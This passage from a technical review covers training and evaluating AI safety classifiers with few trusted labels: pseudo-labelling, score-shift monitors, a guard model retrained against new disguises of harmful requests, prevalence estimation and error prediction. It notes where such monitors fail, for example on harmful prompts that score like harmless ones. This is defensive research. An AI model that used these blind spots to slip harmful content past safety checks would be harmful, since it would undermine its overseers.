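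| Labels left in each reduced class | Labelled images only | FixMatch | FixMatch with alignment | Credibility propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75.9% | 96.1% | 97.4% | 94.5% |
| 4 | 64.0% | 68.3% | 92.7% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 58.1% | 54.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |

With two labels in each reduced class, plain FixMatch did worse than training on the labelled images alone. Alignment, which pushes the predicted class totals towards an expected distribution, helped because the unlabelled images were balanced. With all the labels kept but two classes removed from the unlabelled images, alignment lowered FixMatch from 90.7% to 88.4%, below the 89.4% from training on the labelled images alone.

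Credibility propagation gives ambiguous examples almost no weight. An example's credibility is its similarity to labelled and pseudo-labelled examples of the predicted class, minus its highest similarity to any other class. If a text has a similarity of 0.99 to harmful examples and 0.98 to safe ones, its credibility is only 0.01. An ordinary soft label of about 0.50 would still pull the student model's score towards the middle. The method also averages its pseudo-labels over many passes through the data. In its developers' tests, it always beat training on labelled data alone, but with plentiful, well-matched data it scored 95.0%, compared with 98.0% for FixMatch.

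Some of the tests added unlabelled images from unknown classes, and most methods still performed well. The test set did not include those classes, so a classifier could ignore the unknown images and still score well. The results are therefore less reassuring for safety classifiers, which have to flag new kinds of harm.

Another approach skips pseudo-labels and assumes that nearly all new data belong to one class. Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026), in *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*, trained a classifier to tell images by OpenAI's DALL·E 3 from all others. They had 200 labelled DALL·E 3 images and 67 from each of three other generators. The unlabelled set had 67 images from each of 14 sources, one of which was DALL·E 3 itself. If DALL·E 3 is the positive class, the loss is

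L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ (1/m) Σ ℓ(0, f(xⱼ))

The second part treats every unlabelled image as negative, although about 7% of them are positive. To stop the classifier from calling everything negative, the researchers chose λ so that the loss on the labelled images stayed near or below twice its original value. They compared this constrained optimisation with self-training at a confidence threshold of 90%. Average precision, a measure of the area under the precision-recall curve, was:

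| Method | Three generators with labels | Three harder generators without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 0.993 | 0.903 |
| Pseudo-labels | 0.994 | 0.923 |
| Constrained optimisation | 0.992 | 0.928 |

Pseudo-labels did slightly better on the familiar generators and constrained optimisation on the harder ones. Thieu and colleagues conclude that pseudo-labels mainly reinforce patterns already in the labelled data. The evidence for this is weak, because on the harder generators pseudo-labels achieved four-fifths of the gain from constrained optimisation, and the two methods differed by only 0.005. The unlabelled set included images from all three of the harder generators, which the researchers call unseen, so these scores don't show how either method would handle a generator released later.

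A safety team could try the same approach by treating all recent traffic as safe while requiring the classifier to keep flagging its labelled harmful examples. If 1% of the traffic is harmful, only 1% of the assumed labels would be wrong. This could reduce false alarms on new harmless topics, but it treats unreported outputs as safe, which is a particular problem for new harms that the labelled examples don't cover.

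### Detecting a shift from the scores

A developer can watch for shifts by comparing recent scores with older ones. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_recent(z) − F_reference(z)|, over all scores z

F(z) is the share of scores at or below z. If 90% of the reference scores are below 0.5 but only 40% of recent ones are, D is at least 0.5. Leong's monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference and raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold set on streams without a shift.

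In the corrected results, the monitor detected 86.8% of shifts without also raising an alarm on a matching stream that had no shift. With a window of 100, detection took 39.7 prompts on average, though this varied by classifier. For prompts that mixed languages, the monitor needed about 32 prompts with a DeBERTa classifier but 94 with Llama Guard 3.

These shifts were much more obvious than most real ones. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a new source, usually harmful ones, so the share of harmful prompts jumped from zero to nearly 100%. Leong acknowledges that the test measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of a loss in accuracy. An alarm may mean that the classifier is correctly flagging a wave of harmful prompts. The absence of an alarm doesn't establish safety either, because new harmful prompts that score like harmless ones barely change the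 score distribution.

Small changes in prevalence are also hard to detect by comparing score distributions. If prevalence rises from 1% to 2%, the two distributions can differ by at most 0.01, while two samples of 100 scores from the same source typically differ by about 0.12 by chance. Detecting the change would take samples of at least 37,000 scores. The share of outputs flagged is more sensitive. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, it would rise from 2.8% to 3.6%, a change that samples of about 4,000 outputs could reveal. On mixed production traffic, Leong's monitor raised 5.4 times as many false alarms when its threshold had not been set on similar traffic.

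After an alarm, Leong's system tries to identify texts on which the classifier should abstain. It gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new texts, then uses the weighted examples to reset the thresholds for abstaining. This failed without warning for three of the four classifiers, because the old and new texts were so easy to tell apart that every old example got the minimum weight. Compressing the activations to 32 dimensions helped on one kind of shift. But no weighting can supply information about the new texts if no old examples resemble them.

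### A guard model updated from production traffic

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter guard model that the security company Sangfor updated six times after March 2026. Each update addressed a threat that the deployed version had let through. Three of the threats were new ways of disguising a harmful request, and three were new harm categories, such as help with gambling.

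Sangfor's security staff confirmed each threat, described its limits and provided at least 30 labelled examples. For a new way of disguising harmful requests, language models rewrote harmful and safe requests that staff had already labelled, and each rewrite kept the original's label. For a new category of harmful request, the models wrote harmful examples and safe ones on the same topic. Another model checked the labels against the staff's description. Each round produced about 4,000 examples and took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Sangfor used the deployed model's classifications to help decide which examples to keep, but never as labels.

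Pseudo-labels from the deployed model would have worked badly here. On gambling texts, the original model caught 42.6% of harmful texts and flagged 17.8% of safe ones. In a pool of 500 harmful and 500 safe texts, it would label about 700 as safe, and 41% of those labels would be wrong. On one of the new disguises, it flagged 67% of safe texts.

After each update, the model's F1 on the new threat was between 96 and 99. The comparison with other guard models is less informative. Llama Guard 3 scored below 1 on false claims about which country a territory belongs to, but this mostly reflects a difference in policy. These claims never triggered retraining in AdaptiveGuard, a system that retrains when inputs look unusual, because they read like ordinary text. Sangfor's process failed on one of 15 threats, an attack in a language that the generating models handled poorly. Some of the researchers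 work for Sangfor, which sells the product, and no independent group has reported a test.

The updated model lost very little of its earlier performance. After the sixth round, F1 on the five earlier threats was at most 0.6 points below its level when the model was first trained on them. On the OpenAI moderation set, F1 was 77.0 before the updates, fell to 73.8 after the fourth and ended at 76.8. On the other five general benchmarks, F1 ended higher than it began. Ming and colleagues attribute this to training each version afresh on all the examples kept from earlier rounds. Those examples keep their old labels, so after a policy change, staff would have to find and relabel the affected ones.

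## Measuring a classifier with few trusted labels

A developer who updates a classifier needs trusted labels to test whether it has improved, and the test can take more labels than training did.

### How many labels recall needs

If a developer measures recall r on h harmful examples, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96√(r(1 − r)/h). A margin of 10 percentage points requires 96 harmful examples when recall is 50%, where the margin is widest, and 62 when recall is 80%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, people would have to label about 96,000 random outputs to find 96 harmful ones, or 62,000 to find 62.

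Training examples are easier to collect than test examples because they can come from a keyword search or a language model. Harmful test examples have to represent the harm that occurs in deployment. If people find them with a keyword search, the measured recall covers only harm that contains the keywords.

Sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately reduces the cost. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of 100,000 outputs, and people check a random sample from each group:

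| | Outputs | Checked | Harmful among those checked | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 600 |
| Unflagged | 99,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 198 |

Estimated recall is 600 / 798, or 75%. But finding 2 harmful outputs among 1,000 unflagged ones is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.024% to 0.72%, so the classifier may have missed as few as 24 harmful outputs or as many as 714. Even if it caught exactly 600, recall could be anywhere from 46% to 96%. Sampling error in the flagged group alone would move recall only between 73% and 77%, so the next labels should go to unflagged outputs. If people checked 4,000 of those and found 8 harmful ones, the range for recall would narrow to between 61% and 88%.

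Developers can also sample suspicious outputs more heavily and correct for it afterwards. If an output is ten times as likely as another to enter the sample, it counts a tenth as much in the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that combines this kind of sampling with labels from a language model. The model's behaviour can drift, so the system needs continued checks against human labels. Weighted sampling helps less with harmful outputs that have very low scores. If people check 500 of the 95,000 lowest-scoring outputs and find nothing harmful, the 95,000 could still contain about 570 harmful outputs.

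### Choosing settings with few labels

Developers also use trusted labels to choose settings, such as a confidence threshold or the number of training rounds. Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, pointed out that researchers often left these validation labels out when reporting how many labels a method used. On a standard set of house-number photographs, many papers trained on 1,000 labels but chose settings with about 7,000 others. A developer with 8,000 labels would train on most of them.

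Oliver and colleagues calculated that measuring an error rate to within one percentage point takes nearly 20,000 validation examples. Their formula is cautious because it holds for any error rate. At an error rate of 5%, the usual approximation gives about 1,800. That is still more than the 1,000 training labels in their house-number experiment, where the semi-supervised methods had test errors between 5.4% and 7.6%. With only 100 validation labels, random variation was larger than the differences between methods, even when all the methods were scored on the same examples.

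A small validation set can still improve the settings of a single method. *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) found that tuning with a limited labelling budget raised test performance on four datasets.

The supervised classifier needs to be tuned as carefully as the semi-supervised one. Laine and Aila reported that the Π-model cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 12.4% with 4,000 labels. When Oliver and colleagues gave the supervised classifier and the Π-model 1,000 tuning trials each, the Π-model cut the error only from 20.3% to 16.4%.

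Recent safety papers still commonly use validation sets larger than their training sets. Dinută and colleagues used 8,557 labels for validation and as few as 200 for training, Wang and colleagues used about 900 and 100, and Park and colleagues used 100 and 32. To measure how much the unlabelled data helped, a researcher should give the supervised classifier the same total number of labels and let it train on the validation labels if that works better.

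### Correcting a model's labels with trusted ones

A small trusted sample can be more informative when a developer combines it with a model's labels for many other outputs. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, the trusted sample measures the model's average error, and subtracting that error corrects the model's average on the unlabelled data. Let g(x) be 1 if the model labels a text harmful and 0 if not. With n trusted labels and m unlabelled outputs, the estimated prevalence is

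π = (1/m) Σ g(xⱼ) − (1/n) Σ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 √(variance of (g − y) / n + variance of g / m)

Suppose people label 1,000 random outputs and find 12 harmful ones. These labels alone give a prevalence of 1.2%, with a margin of 0.67 percentage points. A language model then judges the same 1,000 outputs and 100,000 others. The table compares an accurate judge with a noisy one:

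| Judge | Harmful outputs caught in sample | False alarms in sample | Share flagged of the 100,000 | Corrected estimate | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 11 of 12 | 2 | 1.4% | 1.3% | 0.35 |
| Noisy | 10 of 12 | 20 | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.92 |

The noisy judge flags 30 of the 1,000 outputs although only 12 are harmful, so it overstates prevalence by 1.8 points. Subtracting this from 2.9% gives 1.1%. Compared with using the trusted labels alone, the accurate judge roughly halves the margin, but the noisy judge widens it. These margins rely on a large-sample approximation, so the accurate judge's margin is rough because it depends on only three mistakes.

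*PPI++* (2023) handles noisy judges by multiplying the model's labels by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. Setting λ = 0 uses only the trusted labels, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased. For the noisy judge in the example, a λ of about 0.33 reduces the margin to 0.58 points, slightly smaller than with the trusted labels alone.

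The basic method assumes that the trusted and unlabelled outputs are random samples from the same distribution, although Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to some kinds of distribution shift. Outputs that users reported, or that people labelled because the classifier was uncertain about them, are not random samples. The method also assumes that the judge has not learned from the trusted sample. If a developer adjusts the judge's prompt until it fits those 1,000 labels, its error will be lower on them than on other outputs, and the correction will be wrong.

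A developer who has to train and correct a model with the same few labels can split them in half. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead rotates the labels, so that each one helps train some models and correct others. In its experiments, rotating the labels gave narrower and more stable intervals than splitting them.

Recall is still hard to measure when harm is rare. In the earlier example, a judge could label all 99,000 unflagged outputs, but its labels would add no information if it missed the same two harmful outputs as the classifier and flagged nothing else.

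### Errors in the test labels

If the teacher also labels the test set, the score measures how well the student imitates the teacher. In the tests by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 73.6% of harmful prompts and 4.8% of safe ones. Suppose it labels a test set of 500 harmful and 500 safe prompts at those rates. An exact copy of Llama Guard would have an F1 of 1, while a classifier that was right about every prompt would have only 0.83.

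Da Cruz Filho and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their test labels from existing benchmarks. But they translated the benchmarks' categories into their own seven and did not check the results against human judgement. They argue that a systematic error in this translation would affect all models alike and leave their ranking unchanged. That isn't guaranteed, because some models may make the same mistakes as the test labels while others don't:

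| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches among 950 correct test labels | 870 | 880 |
| Matches among 50 wrong test labels | 40 | 10 |
| Measured accuracy | 91% | 89% |
| True accuracy | 88% | 92% |

In this invented case, A looks better because it repeats most of the wrong labels.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found a milder form of this problem in ten popular datasets, where they estimated that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong on average. Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking of models on ImageNet. But on the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. If the share of such images rose by 6%, the small ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.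 The risk may be greater for safety classifiers, since some safety datasets appear to have higher error rates.

To compare the accuracy of two classifiers, people need to recheck only the labels of test examples on which the classifiers disagree. When both give a text the same verdict, its label affects both scores equally. If they disagree on 60 of 1,000 texts, 60 careful labels are enough to correct the measured difference in accuracy.

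### Setting the threshold

To limit false alarms, a developer can score a set of trusted safe outputs and place the threshold so that only 1% score above it. With 200 safe outputs, just two would score above it, so the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%.

When harm is rare, unlabelled traffic can give a tighter limit on the false-positive rate. If 99.9% of outputs are safe and the classifier flags 1% of all outputs, its false-positive rate can't exceed 0.01 / 0.999, or about 1%. The developer can set the threshold to flag the highest-scoring 1% of 100,000 recent outputs. This requires evidence that harmful outputs are rare, but it doesn't require labelling individual outputs. The developer shouldn't keep resetting the threshold to flag 1%, because most of an attack that made up 5% of traffic would then get through.

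A threshold tuned only on harmful examples will be too low, because nothing in the data penalises false alarms. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had no harmless prompts in their development set, so they left every threshold at 0.5.

F1 on a balanced test set can favour the wrong classifier. Suppose classifier X has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, while classifier Y has a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On balanced data, X has the higher F1, 0.90 against 0.85. On 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, X catches 15 more harmful outputs than Y but raises 9,990 false alarms, compared with 999 for Y.

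Na compared two guard models with similar average F1 scores, about 83 for LeanGuard and 82 for a model that reasons before answering. At a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard's recall was 44.8%, while the reasoning model's was 10.1%. Na attributes this gap to the reasoning model's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and so rank texts poorly. Each score was the probability of the word that states the verdict. Another scoring method, such as averaging several verdicts, might narrow the gap.

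### Which outputs to label next

Active learning means using the current classifier to choose which examples people label next. Markov and colleagues chose some production texts at random, some with high scores for a harm category, and some with scores near 0.5. To make the selection more varied, they weighted groups of texts by the square root of their size, so a group 100 times as large as another supplied only about 10 times as many examples.

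They compared this mixture with random sampling over three rounds. In each round, a classifier scored 500,000 production texts, and people labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning had an undesired label, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For hateful threats, the share was 0.67% instead of 0.03%, which is about 13 examples in 2,000 instead of fewer than one. Active learning also improved the classifier more than random sampling did in every category. They did not test the three ways of choosing texts separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

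Active learning can overlook a kind of harm that the first labelled set did not contain. The classifier confidently scores such texts as safe, so they aren't picked for labelling as uncertain or suspicious. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) points out that researchers have tested active learning at a prevalence of 1% or less mainly with older models, and that overall scores hide this failure. In one experiment it describes, researchers started with a keyword search, and active learning with BERT improved recall. But they measured recall only for the whole class, so they couldn't tell whether active learning had found what the keywords missed.

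Disagreement between verdicts also misses a model's consistent errors. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a guard model judged each training prompt in WildGuardMix four times. It was right all four times on 85% of the prompts, and the researchers treated prompts with two or three correct verdicts as difficult. Without labels, a developer can look for split verdicts instead, but this misses prompts that the model gets wrong every time, because the verdicts agree. Difficult prompts are also not always the best training data. Further training on them with reinforcement learning raised F1 on some tasks but lowered the overall score.

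Comparing the classifier with a different model can reveal some of these confident mistakes, if the other model doesn't share them. Random audits can find the rest, but slowly. If a missed kind of harm makes up 0.1% of outputs, people have to label about 3,000 random outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. The same labels can help estimate prevalence and recall. Labels from active learning can't be used this way without correction. In Markov and colleagues' data, they would have put the share of undesired texts at 40% instead of 3.4%.

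Rare categories need separate attention. After several rounds of active learning, Markov and colleagues still had very few examples of some subcategories, so they showed a language model existing examples, prompted it to write more, and had people label the results.

They also found that random checks of their annotators' work were uninformative, since annotators agree easily on the many harmless texts. For each category, their auditors instead checked ten texts that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the classifier had scored above 0.5. These checks can reveal wrong labels in a rare category, but they can't reveal harm that both the annotators and the classifier missed.

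### Predicting a guard model's errors

Privacy rules can prevent people from reading production text. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tests whether another model can predict when a guard model is wrong, without any labels from the monitored data. The predictor receives a text and the guard model's verdict on it. The paper uses 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, planted instructions and harmless text, and tests each predictor on a dataset left out of its training.

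Assuming that every verdict is correct gives an accuracy equal to the guard model's own. The predictors had to beat that baseline:

| Guard model | Accuracy of its verdicts | GPT-5.4 with ten examples (best prompt) | Fine-tuned Phi-4 14B | Small network on text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 73.4% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% | 76.1% | 70.6% |
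| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 69% | 82.7% | 76.2% | 70.3% |

GPT-5.4 improved on the baseline on average for every guard model, but with Qwen3Guard, its three prompts helped on only six to eight of the 13 datasets. The paper gives the smallest average gain from GPT-5.4 as 10.1 points, but its table lists one of 8.5.

With only two labels, predicting that a "safe" verdict is wrong is the same as labelling the text harmful. Much of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better safety classifier than the guard models it checked. This would also explain why the gain was largest for the weakest guard model.

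The predictors were much less useful for estimating a guard model's overall accuracy. Among those that gave probabilities, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was at least 0.21. A developer who averaged these probabilities could therefore badly misestimate the model's accuracy. Faulkner and colleagues recommend using the scores to rank verdicts instead, so that the most doubtful ones go to a stronger model.

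Ranking reduced errors among the accepted verdicts. Accepting every verdict gave error rates of 33% to 44%. With the best predictor for each guard model, the researchers could accept 24% to 36% of verdicts while keeping the error rate at or below 10%. The rest would need another check. When privacy rules also kept the text from the predictor, so that it had only a noisy binary fingerprint, the researchers could accept 14% of gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts within the same error limit, and under 2% of the verdicts from the other two guard models.

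The researchers measured these error rates using labels from the left-out datasets. A developer with no production labels could rank verdicts the same way, but couldn't tell which cut-off keeps errors below 10%.
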